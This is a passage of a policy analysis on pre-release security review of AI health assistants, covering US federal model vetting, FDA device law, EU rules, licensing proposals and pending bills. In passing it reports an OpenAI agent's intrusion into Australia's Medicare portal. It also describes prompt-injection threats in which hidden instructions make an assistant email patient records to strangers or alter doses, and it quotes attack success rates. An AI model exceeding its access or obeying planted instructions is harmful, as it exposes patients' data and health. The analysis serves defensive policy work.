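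Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework applies to closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. Officials from across the administration take part in the review. The models stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the ones they plan to release.

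Testing a near-final version makes sense because an earlier one might behave differently. But developers can add health features long after they release a model. OpenAI, for example, changed the ChatGPT product to let it use connected medical records in any conversation. A review of the underlying model alone would not have shown how that change affected patients' data.

Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are exempt. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report the exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, citing three people familiar with the policy. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies they were considering extending the review to open-weight models. The exemption matters in case 5 because a start-up can download an open model and run its treatment app on its own servers. It would have more control than a start-up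 that rents a model, since nobody could update the model without its knowledge. But if someone later found a serious flaw, the model's developer could not recall the downloaded copies.

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished on October 13, and no public version seems to have appeared since. Axios reported in September that even the companies at an August meeting could not scan or photograph it, and that the framework lacks any process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents that advanced models cause before their release.

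### The September accord and its auditors

On September 29, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). The accord calls for four layers of control (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor or evaluator to assess it, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this.

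The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the White House published a set that the six companies had agreed to. The Next Web's *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (2026) lists them. By December 31, each company must form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it must have minimum internal standards in place and should aim to have convened its board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The commitments remain voluntary, although Trump called the accord morally binding, Mascellino reports.

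The audits are the part of the accord closest to security vetting, because the auditors will not be the people who built the models. They will assess whether a company's controls work, but the company could release a new model or health feature before the auditors examine it. The company also chooses its own auditor. Amazon, which offers patients its Health AI assistant, is not one of the six signatories.

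The accord lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats among the risks to monitor. Under the accord, companies should also ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. This commitment would plausibly cover an incident like the OpenAI agent's intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal. It is less clear whether it covers an assistant that has permission to read a patient's records and follows a hidden instruction to email them to a stranger.

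### Model review and device review compared

| | Model review under the order | FDA review of a device |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | The developer volunteers a model that the NSA's director considers capable enough at hacking | A maker wants to sell a product with a medical intended use, and no exemption applies |
| What reviewers examine | The model's cyber capabilities | The finished product's safety, effectiveness and security |
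| Who bears the burden of proof | The government, in effect; the developer has nothing to prove | The maker |
| What happens on failure | The order provides for no penalty or delay | The maker cannot lawfully sell the device |
| Health harms | Absent from the order; benchmark and framework not public | Central to the review |
| Patient data | Absent from the order; benchmark and framework not public | Partly covered |

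A review trigger based on a model's capabilities is harder to avoid than one based on intended use. A company can keep a chatbot out of FDA review by making only modest claims about it, but changing its advertising wouldn't reduce a model's ability to hack. Under the present order, however, a company can avoid review by not submitting the model.

The burden of proof matters most when evidence is missing. The FDA can delay a device if its maker's security file is incomplete, but the developer of a general-purpose model can release it if government testers run out of time.

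Thirty days is much shorter than the FDA's targets for device review, but it would be long enough for useful security tests. Automated testing could even run the roughly 30,000 attacks needed to rule out a success rate above 0.01%, at about 1,000 a day. The larger obstacles are that the order has no provision for such tests and the developer could ignore the results.

The government's testers probably don't examine health harms or patient data, but outsiders can't confirm this because the benchmark is classified and the framework is unpublished. The order's only reference to health care is a provision to help operators such as rural hospitals get cybersecurity tools. It does not call for tests of medical advice or of leaks from medical records, and published accounts of the framework mention neither. The accord refers to biosecurity, but this presumably means dangerous pathogens, which have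 little to do with whether a chatbot recommends the right dose.

If the testers did check, they might find that a new model readily obeyed instructions hidden in documents. The developer's fix would reach every product built on the model, but the testers would not know what each product could do with patients' data. Device reviewers might receive some findings about the model through a confidential master file of the kind the FDA suggested in August, but that would be voluntary too.

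### Secrecy and voluntary participation

More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports their argument that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers, because smaller and open-source companies were mostly absent from the August preview. Some of those companies worry that customers will come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved" (Fortune, 2026). That worry seems realistic in health care. A hospital choosing between two models might take a federal review as evidence that one will protect its patients' data, even though the reviewers measured only how well it could hack.

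One reply is that the framework puts no burden on most small companies, since open models are exempt and companies with less advanced systems will probably fall outside it, according to Axios. There is also a good case for keeping the tests secret, because developers could train for published tests and attackers could learn from them. But that doesn't justify keeping the rules on which models are covered secret. Tech Policy Press suggests officials could keep the attack tests classified and publish a screen, based on computing power or capability, so developers would know whether to expect a review.

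The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 9, 2026) objects to the secrecy for a different reason. The NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. The Federation would use federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as third-party assessors and leave the final decision to government agencies. It would also have the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, which the order does not define.

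The Federation accepts that adding an assessor would cause delay but considers this manageable, since the centres already work for the Defense Department and have secure facilities and trained staff. The centres also don't rely on money from AI developers, so they should be more independent than an auditor that a company hires under the accord. But for health assistants, a better assessor would help only if the government also widened the test beyond cyber capabilities.

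Other critics object that the review is voluntary. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said AI companies "cannot be trusted to do the right thing voluntarily", and Senator Bernie Sanders said the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans", California Insider reports. The White House defended the order as a way to balance innovation with security.

A stronger defence is that large developers have other reasons to cooperate. A source told Axios, in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". Conner even calls it a "de facto" licensing system. After what happened to Anthropic in June, few large developers would want to seem uncooperative. They will probably submit their models, but there is much less assurance that they will fix a weakness that matters only to patients, because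 nobody in the process seems to be asking about one.

Informal pressure also has critics. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, a commentary on the export controls, opposes FDA-style licensing of models but also objects to officials blocking a model without clear standards. It calls for Congress to write those standards and put civilian authorities in charge. An article in Lawfare likewise argues that Congress will have to act if the government wants to switch models on and off. The proposed Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require independent audits and security testing of frontier systems, according to Tech Policy Press.

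### The European Union

The European Union has binding rules for general-purpose models and separate ones for medical devices. Under its AI Act of 2024, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them since August 2025, although models released before then have until August 2027 to comply. Developers of the most powerful models must also carry out adversarial testing, reduce systemic risks (defined to include serious effects on public health), report serious incidents and protect the model from attackers. They don't need approval before release, but under the Act's timetable the European Commission gained the power to fine them in August 2026. The Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, sets security requirements for medical software. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs an outside body's approval before sale, but as in the United States,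 this depends on the maker's intended purpose, so an ordinary chatbot may escape it. The AI Act also contains cybersecurity rules for AI in medical devices, covering threats such as data poisoning and deceptive inputs. Those rules do not apply yet. They were originally due to take effect in August 2027, and the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025.

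## Ways to extend the regime, and the case for and against each

No federal programme in the United States requires a security check on consumer health assistants before release. Device law is the natural place to add one, because the FDA can already keep an insecure product off the market. The argument for extending it has five premises:

1. Attacks on health assistants could do enough harm to justify a security check before release.
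2. Device law already contains such a check.
3. The check can work for systems that accept open-ended input and change often.
4. Congress or the FDA can bring health assistants into scope without also bringing in search engines and books.
5. Extending device law would work better than the alternatives.

### Is a check before release worth the delay?

The main reason to doubt the first premise is that nobody has publicly documented a patient being injured by an attack on a health assistant. Email services also hold much medical information, and no agency tests them before release. If a company is careless, the FTC can act afterwards and injured patients can sue.

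Delaying AI health tools can hurt patients too. In an interview with Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, researcher Alon Bergman described a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its doctors. A patient who now waits weeks or drives for hours could see an AI agent online instead. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that a badly calibrated framework could keep useful tools from patients. It counts better access in underserved communities among the technology's main benefits.

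The harm from a delay depends on what patients use in the meantime. If OpenAI waits two weeks before putting a new model into ChatGPT's health features, users keep the old model and lose only two weeks of improvement. A six-month delay to the first service in a town without a doctor is much worse. But a patient with no doctor is also more vulnerable to an attack, because nobody else will notice if an attacker has changed a dose.

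Waiting for documented injuries is risky because patients would probably mistake an attack for an ordinary error. A widely used assistant also exposes so many people that even a small success rate matters. Suppose one in 10,000 of OpenAI's 300 million weekly health users, or 30,000 people, comes across a hidden instruction in a given week. If 3.77% of the instructions work, as in OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, the attack succeeds against about 1,100 people. The exposure rate is hypothetical, and many successful attacks would be harmless.

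The first premise is therefore convincing for a check that takes days or weeks, especially if the assistant can read medical records or act on the user's behalf, but much less so for a review that takes most of a year.

### What the FDA's review would need to add

The second premise is true, but the existing check is a poor fit for prompt injection and stolen records. The contents of the check are easier to change than the powers behind it. Section 524B lets the Secretary of Health and Human Services add security requirements by regulation. The FDA can also recognise technical standards written by outside bodies, which companies use to show that their devices are sound. A standard for health assistants could specify how many attacks to try, which features to leave switched on, and how many attacks may succeed. The FDA already runs a scheme that accredits laboratories for some other kinds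 of device testing, so it would have a model for using outside testers.

The Chamber wants industry and standards bodies to help write the evaluation standards. These groups know the technology, but companies that help set a pass mark have an interest in setting it low. Eric Bressman, a doctor and researcher at the same Pennsylvania institute, sees this happening in early experiments with AI prescribing. In his account for Penn LDI, "companies define their own benchmarks", persuade regulators to accept them, and promise to study performance later.

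### Four models in seven weeks

The pace of model releases is the most serious problem for the third premise. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18, 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The FDA's goal for reviewing a 510(k) device submission is 90 days, which is longer than the period in which Google released all four models.

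Suppose Google put each new model into a health assistant and needed a 510(k) every time. If the four releases were evenly spaced over the 49 days, Google would have a new model about every 16 days, and five newer ones by the time the FDA decided on the first. It would file about 22 applications a year and usually have five or six under review at once. At the fiscal 2026 fee of roughly $26,000, they would cost less than $600,000 a year, which is trivial for Google. The delay would matter far more, partly because the newer models might resist attacks better.

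The example somewhat exaggerates the problem, because Google's models differ in size and purpose, and Google does not have to put all of them into a health product. A company could also keep its health assistant on one model for six months while releasing others elsewhere, though patients would miss any security fixes in the meantime.

It would be better to review the product and the model separately. The FDA or an outside laboratory would examine which records the assistant can open, where it can send them, and when it must ask the user first. These controls usually change less often than the model. For each new model, the company would run a new set of test attacks under a predetermined change control plan.

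The tests could fit into the time available. Ruling out an attack success rate above 0.01% takes 30,000 attempts, or about 1,900 a day for 16 days. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes 3,000 attempts, which a laboratory running 1,000 a day could finish in three days.

Requiring zero successful attacks would be a bad pass mark, though. A model with a true attack success rate of 0.05% would fail a 3,000-attempt test about 78% of the time. If the plan allowed up to three successes, that model would pass 93% of the time, while one with a rate of 0.5% would pass only about once in 5,000 tests. But the guarantee would be weaker, because three successes in 3,000 attempts are consistent with a true rate as high as about 0.26%. These figures assume that the attempts are independent and resemble real attacks.

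So the third premise holds only if the FDA doesn't require a new application for every model. A start-up that rents its model would also need advance notice of updates from the provider, or it couldn't run the tests in time.

### Health advice, search engines and books

In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher of *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* liable to two people who had relied on the book, eaten a poisonous species and needed liver transplants. It ruled this way partly because it did not regard the book's ideas as a product. A law that regulated anything containing medical information would cover such books, along with websites and search engines, and would probably be unconstitutional.

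Congress could pass a narrower law covering only software that uses information about a particular person to advise that person on diagnosing or treating a condition. An encyclopaedia would fall outside the law because it gives every reader the same text. The Supreme Court drew a similar distinction in investment law in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), holding that publishers of genuine, impersonal investment newsletters did not have to register as investment advisers because they did not tailor their advice to individual clients.

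The line is less clear for search engines, which now often write an answer above the list of links. If someone types that they are 58, take warfarin and have a nosebleed that won't stop, the answer could well be individualised advice. Device law can cover that function without covering the rest of the search engine. Congress could also limit the duties to products that store health information, connect to medical records or take actions. This would exclude most one-off searches, but it would also exclude the ordinary chatbot asked about chest pain in case 1.

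Companies would probably argue that a chatbot's answers are speech. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court treated creating and sharing information as speech and struck down Vermont's limits on the commercial use of doctors' prescribing records. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), it declined to treat professional speech as a separate category with less protection. Courts have not settled how this applies to AI. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a case about a teenager's suicide declined at an early stage to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

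A security requirement should be easier to defend than a rule about what counts as good medical advice. A tester can ask an assistant the same question with and without a hidden instruction and count how often the instruction changes the answer, so the government doesn't have to decide which answer is right. The test works less well when the attack is a convincing false guideline, because changing the answer may then be reasonable. Tests for leaked records raise fewer free-speech questions because they concern where the data goes.

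A requirement to get permission before releasing a chatbot could still be challenged as a prior restraint, meaning a restriction imposed before anyone speaks. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censorship systems to provide prompt decisions and quick access to a court. A short deadline for decisions would therefore help legally as well as commercially. The fourth premise is sound for a narrowly written security law, although no wording will settle every case.

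The fifth premise depends on how Congress or the FDA extends the regime, and there are five main routes.

### (a) The FDA applies the present definition

Without waiting for Congress, the FDA could tell OpenAI that the part of ChatGPT that interprets symptoms is a medical device and ask the company to submit an application. The security duties in section 524B would then apply. Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argued in a piece for the Petrie-Flom Center that ChatGPT Health was legally a device, which supports this approach.

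OpenAI could challenge the decision, and would have a better chance of winning than a few years ago. For 40 years, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so a judge would now decide independently what "intended for use" means. In March 2025, a federal court in Texas threw out the FDA's rule on tests that laboratories develop for their own use, holding that the tests were professional services, not devices.

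OpenAI might argue that its chatbot also provides a service. That argument is weaker for software, because Congress in effect accepted in 2016 that software can be a device. But a court might hesitate to let the FDA use a 1976 definition to regulate a product with hundreds of millions of users. In 2000, the Supreme Court refused to let the agency regulate tobacco under its general powers. States normally regulate the practice of medicine, and Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job.

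This route would cover connected consumer products (case 2), treatment apps (case 5) and most agents (case 6), along with diagnostic tools for doctors that fail the conditions for exclusion (case 4). It might cover the ordinary chatbot (case 1) but would miss most note-drafting (case 3). A developer that publishes an open-weight model without a medical purpose would probably have no duties, but a company that turned the model into a treatment app would.

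The main drawback is that the company would have to prove medical safety and effectiveness as well as security. That could take a year or more, and companies might respond by making their assistants' answers vaguer. The FDA has also been moving away from broader review. Some generative features already reach patients without review, including one that the glucose sensor company Dexcom added in 2024 to give wellness recommendations, as MedTech Dive reports.

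The FDA could make this route less demanding by choosing not to enforce the full requirements against companies that submit a security file and an outside test report. This would need no new law, but a company that believed its product wasn't a device might decline to submit them.

### (b) Congress creates a category for individualised health advice

Congress could write the narrower definition into the Act and make section 524B's duties apply whenever a company releases an assistant that meets it, whether or not the FDA has reviewed the assistant's medical advice.

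Thirty days before launch, a company might have to file its plan for fixing vulnerabilities, its list of software components and a report from an accredited laboratory. It could go ahead unless the FDA objected during that time that the tests were inadequate. Later model updates would follow the faster procedure described above. Without the outside test or the FDA's power to object, the requirement would only be a disclosure rule.

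The Act already has a lighter procedure of this kind for some dietary supplements. A company generally has to notify the FDA at least 75 days before selling one with a new ingredient, but doesn't need approval. But in 2022 the FDA proposed a temporary amnesty for late notifications because it was concerned that many companies had never filed. Large AI developers are easier to find than small supplement makers, though the FDA might miss the start-ups in case 5.

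This category would cover cases 1, 2 and 5, and agents in case 6 that advise or treat patients. It would miss case 3, and it would also miss case 4 unless Congress included advice to clinicians. There is a good argument for including case 4 despite the existing exclusion, because doctors can't see a hidden instruction working inside a model.

For open-weight models, the duties would fall on whoever offers the finished assistant to the public. The law would not cover a patient who runs a downloaded model at home, although outside researchers could test the model freely.

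Patients might take an FDA security filing as approval of the medical advice, so the law would need to ban companies from advertising it that way. The greater obstacle is getting Congress to agree on the category. If Congress did, the law would stand up better in court than route (a), because it could expressly authorise the FDA to set the tests, which *Loper Bright* still allows.

### (c) The foundation model master file becomes compulsory

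The FDA suggested a voluntary master file in August. Making it compulsory would address the start-up's lack of information about a rented model. For security purposes, the file would need to include attack results as well as the contents the FDA suggested.

The FDA could create some of this pressure now by refusing to authorise a device until it had adequate information about the model. The start-up would then have to get a file from the developer or change models. But the developer could decide that health start-ups weren't worth the trouble. The FDA would almost certainly need a new law to require a file from a company that never applies to sell a device.

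Even then, this route would help mainly with cases 5 and 6 and the device uses in case 4. It would not directly help with cases 1 and 3, and it would directly help with case 2 only if the FDA treated the consumer product as a device. A fix to the underlying model could still benefit all six.

Open-weight models are harder to cover because the developer may be abroad and many people may publish modified versions. Congress could bar devices from using a model without a file, but this might exclude models that a start-up had tested thoroughly itself. Congress could instead let the start-up or an independent laboratory prepare the file, since either can examine the weights.

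### (d) Widening HIPAA, or checking apps that connect to records

HHS can't extend HIPAA to all consumer apps by regulation, because the 1996 Act limits whom the rules cover. The Health Information Privacy Reform Act, or HIPRA, would set up similar protections outside HIPAA. A Senate committee approved the revised bill 22–0 on July 30, 2026, according to Alston & Bird's *HIPRA Advances Out of Senate HELP Committee* (2026).

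As introduced, HIPRA would apply to whoever "determines the purpose and means of processing" health information, according to the bill text quoted in JD Supra's *Senator Cassidy Introduces Sweeping Health Privacy Bill*. If that definition became law, it would probably cover OpenAI when it handles symptoms typed into ChatGPT as well as connected records. HHS would have 18 months to write privacy, security and breach rules. Even if the bill became law in January 2027, those rules might not be ready until July 2028, and companies would then need time to comply.

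HIPRA's security rules would include physical, technical and administrative safeguards, according to Inside Privacy's *U.S. Senate Introduces the Health Information Privacy Reform Act*. But the bill uses HIPAA as its benchmark, and HIPAA doesn't require an outsider to test a product before release. HHS might be able to add such a test, but a company could argue that Congress had asked only for something like the existing Security Rule.

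Another HIPRA provision could limit the damage from an attack. According to the revised text quoted by Sahha, HHS would have to write rules on the minimum health information needed to "train, develop, validate, modify, or operate" an AI model. If the rules stopped an assistant from loading ten years of records to answer a question about a rash, a hidden instruction in that chat could expose much less data.

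Henry Bair, a doctor training in ophthalmology, supports stronger privacy law but opposes extending HIPAA to cover health conversations with AI because he thinks it is too complex and too closely tied to medical institutions. In Awesome Capital's *The Most Honest Health Conversations May Be Those the Law Doesn't Protect* (2026), a repost of an essay for MedPage Today, he describes a patient who had spent weeks telling ChatGPT about her headaches and her fear of dying, and had told it more than she had told any doctor. He would instead write a new rule for consumer health AI, with limits on reuse, a right to deletion and a ban on targeted advertising without consent. This would do more to protect people from the company than from attackers.

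A more direct option would be to require a security assessment before an assistant could connect to medical records. This would cover case 2, and cases 5 and 6 when they use connected records. Hospitals could refuse the connection until an accredited laboratory had tested the app. HHS would have to change its access rules, which now protect the patient's choice of app, and Congress would probably have to decide whether the test could override that choice.

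Patients could avoid the assessment by downloading their records and pasting them into any chatbot, as many already do with test results and doctor's notes. A slow or expensive assessment would encourage more people to do this, and could keep small apps from reaching patients with rare diseases who need their records in one place. The assessment would still be useful because a live connection gives an assistant continuing access, while an upload contains only what the patient chose. An app built on an open-weight model would go through the same assessment as any other app, but the rule wouldn't affect someone who pasted records into a model on a home computer.

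### (e) The FDA relies on a general model review

A security agency could test each major model once and share the results with the FDA. This would spare 50 start-ups from testing the same model separately, and the testers could use classified knowledge about attacks.

The current federal review under Executive Order 14409 isn't suitable for vetting health assistants because it is voluntary, focuses on models' hacking abilities, and exempts open-weight models. The FDA could accept relevant findings from it now, but Congress would have to make the review compulsory and require tests of hidden instructions and data leaks. The FDA would also need results it could use and discuss, at least in summary, with the device maker.

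Bergman objects that "clinical risk lives at the deployment layer", meaning that it depends on how each product uses the model. Also, the FDA would use the results of a model review only when it reviewed a device, which would happen in cases 5 and 6, some of case 4, and case 2 if the agency regulated it. A model review could reduce duplication, but the finished product would still need its own test.

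### The routes compared

| Route | Legal authority | Cases caught | Cases missed | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Present device definition | Existing law, with a likely court challenge | 2, 5, most of 6 and some of 4; possibly 1 | Most of 3; excluded uses in 4 | Covers medical products built on them |
| (b) Category for individualised advice | New law | 1, 2, 5 and most of 6 | 3; also 4 unless Congress adds it | Covers whoever offers the assistant |
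| (c) Compulsory master file | New law to bind developers | 5, 6 and device uses in 4 | 1 and 3; usually 2 | Hard to enforce against distant developers |
| (d) Wider health privacy law | New law, such as HIPRA | Potentially all, alongside HIPAA | None by design, but no outside test required | Covers companies that process the data |
| (d) Check before connecting to records | New HHS rules, probably a new law | 2; connected products in 5 and 6 | 1, 3, 4 and pasted records | Covers connected apps, not home use |
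| (e) General model review | None to share voluntary results; new law to compel review | Device uses in 4, 5 and 6 | 1 and 3; usually 2 | Exempt from the current review |

Route (b) fits the security problem best because it covers most consumer uses without requiring a full medical review. Its advantage over route (a) depends on Congress acting, and no committee has yet approved such a bill. Routes (c) and (e) would work better as sources of evidence for a product review than as replacements for one. The check on connected apps would be a good narrower option if Congress were unwilling to regulate health advice itself.

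### Licensing AI as clinicians are licensed

Some researchers would replace or supplement device review with a licence. In *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026), Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel propose an Office of Clinical AI Oversight within HHS. Congress would create the office, developers' fees would fund it, and its certificates would bind the states.

Bergman told Penn LDI how this might work in a rural clinic. The AI would first have to score at least as well as the median recent human candidate on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam, and pass any relevant specialist exams. It would then treat patients under supervision, as a newly qualified doctor does, while clinicians reviewed its cases. A successful system would get a licence for certain tasks in that setting. For example, it might be allowed to take histories and suggest next steps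 but not to prescribe. The licence would need renewal every year or two.

Bressman and colleagues made a similar proposal in 2025. According to Penn LDI, they would prefer a federal digital licensing board, but the FDA could keep its role before release. Selected health systems would run the supervised trials, and state medical boards could handle discipline. Regulators could demand a patch, suspend a licence and publish a database of disciplined models. The database would help with security because hospitals could check whether a model had a known weakness.

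Bakul Patel, a Google executive who used to run digital health policy at the FDA, and David Blumenthal of Harvard also want exams, supervised practice and recertification. They call existing device frameworks "ill equipped" for the job (Craven, 2026, *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools*). Either the FDA or a new public-private board could do the certifying. A company in Google's position might benefit from replacing premarket review with a board that industry helped to run, but testing every possible conversation really is difficult.

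*Overcoming regulatory barriers to the implementation of AI agents in healthcare* (Freyer et al., 2025) suggests a more gradual change. Regulators could first use enforcement discretion and voluntary alternative pathways, then move towards granting agents more independence as they demonstrate safe performance. This resembles the softer version of route (a), although a voluntary pathway would do little about a company that chose not to join.

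Licensing suits the agents in case 6 well, because regulators could expand what an agent may do as evidence accumulates. It is less useful for an ordinary chatbot whose maker says it doesn't practise medicine. The licensing exams would also need to include attacks, because a high medical score doesn't guarantee resistance to manipulation, as the MedMisBench experiment showed. Annual renewal would be too slow if the developer changed the model every few weeks. Rittenberg and colleagues (2025) accept in an editorial that some central review before deployment would probably still be necessary.

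Groups that favour faster adoption have written licensing bills for states to copy. Under the Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a state board would need a two-thirds vote to pass any rule that restricts what clinical AI may do or limits entry to the market. A compulsory security test would presumably need the same majority. A related model law, ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*, does not treat software as a clinical AI service merely because it advises a clinician who keeps responsibility for the decision, so it would leave out much of case 4.

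### Other bills in Congress

HIPRA is the most advanced relevant bill, but it hasn't passed either chamber. If it isn't law when this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

H.R. 238 would let AI qualify as a prescriber if a state authorised it and the FDA approved it, according to ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025). The bill could also bring the prescription agent in case 6 into the FDA's security review. Its supporters could make this certain by stating in the bill that section 524B applies.

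Three bills deal with honesty or privacy, but an assistant could probably comply with all of them and still obey an instruction hidden in a clinic letter. The CHATBOT Act would prohibit chatbots from posing as licensed doctors, lawyers or financial professionals, according to Rep. Kevin Mullin's *Lawmakers Introduce Bill to Stop AI Chatbots from Impersonating Doctors, Lawyers* (2026). A proposal from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Mary Gay Scanlon would extend protections against the sale of health and location data to information collected through AI services, according to eWeek's *US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data* (2026). The Senior Chatbot Protection Act, which the AMA supports in its *National Advocacy Update* (2026), would add transparency, privacy and consumer protections for older users.

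### Who would do the reviews

The FDA would struggle to take on this work with its present resources. In February 2025 it dismissed some of its AI and digital health specialists, then asked some to return. In March HHS announced plans to cut about 3,500 FDA jobs. HHS said the cuts would spare device reviewers, but reviewers depend on policy, legal and technical staff.

The FDA may find it harder to get the expertise it needs than to handle the number of applications. Five developers filing as often as Google in the earlier example would submit about 110 a year, while the FDA clears roughly 3,000 devices a year through the 510(k) route. But few people can judge whether a laboratory has attacked a language model properly, and AI companies can pay them much more than the government can. Accredited laboratories could do most of the testing if the FDA kept enough experts to check their work. The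 FDA would also have to stop developers from choosing the most lenient laboratory.

Fees could pay for the vetting, but a flat fee would burden start-ups most. ArentFox Schiff's *Beyond the Algorithm* argues that continuing oversight of health AI is already raising barriers to entry and concentrating the market. Congress could base fees on revenue or number of users, and let start-ups reuse test results for the same model. Otherwise the requirement might leave rural clinics with fewer and more expensive products.

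The FDA's current device fee programme runs until the end of September 2027. Congress usually renews these programmes on time because the agency relies on the money to pay reviewers. The renewal would be an obvious opportunity for Congress to add a security requirement for health assistants and fund the staff to enforce it.
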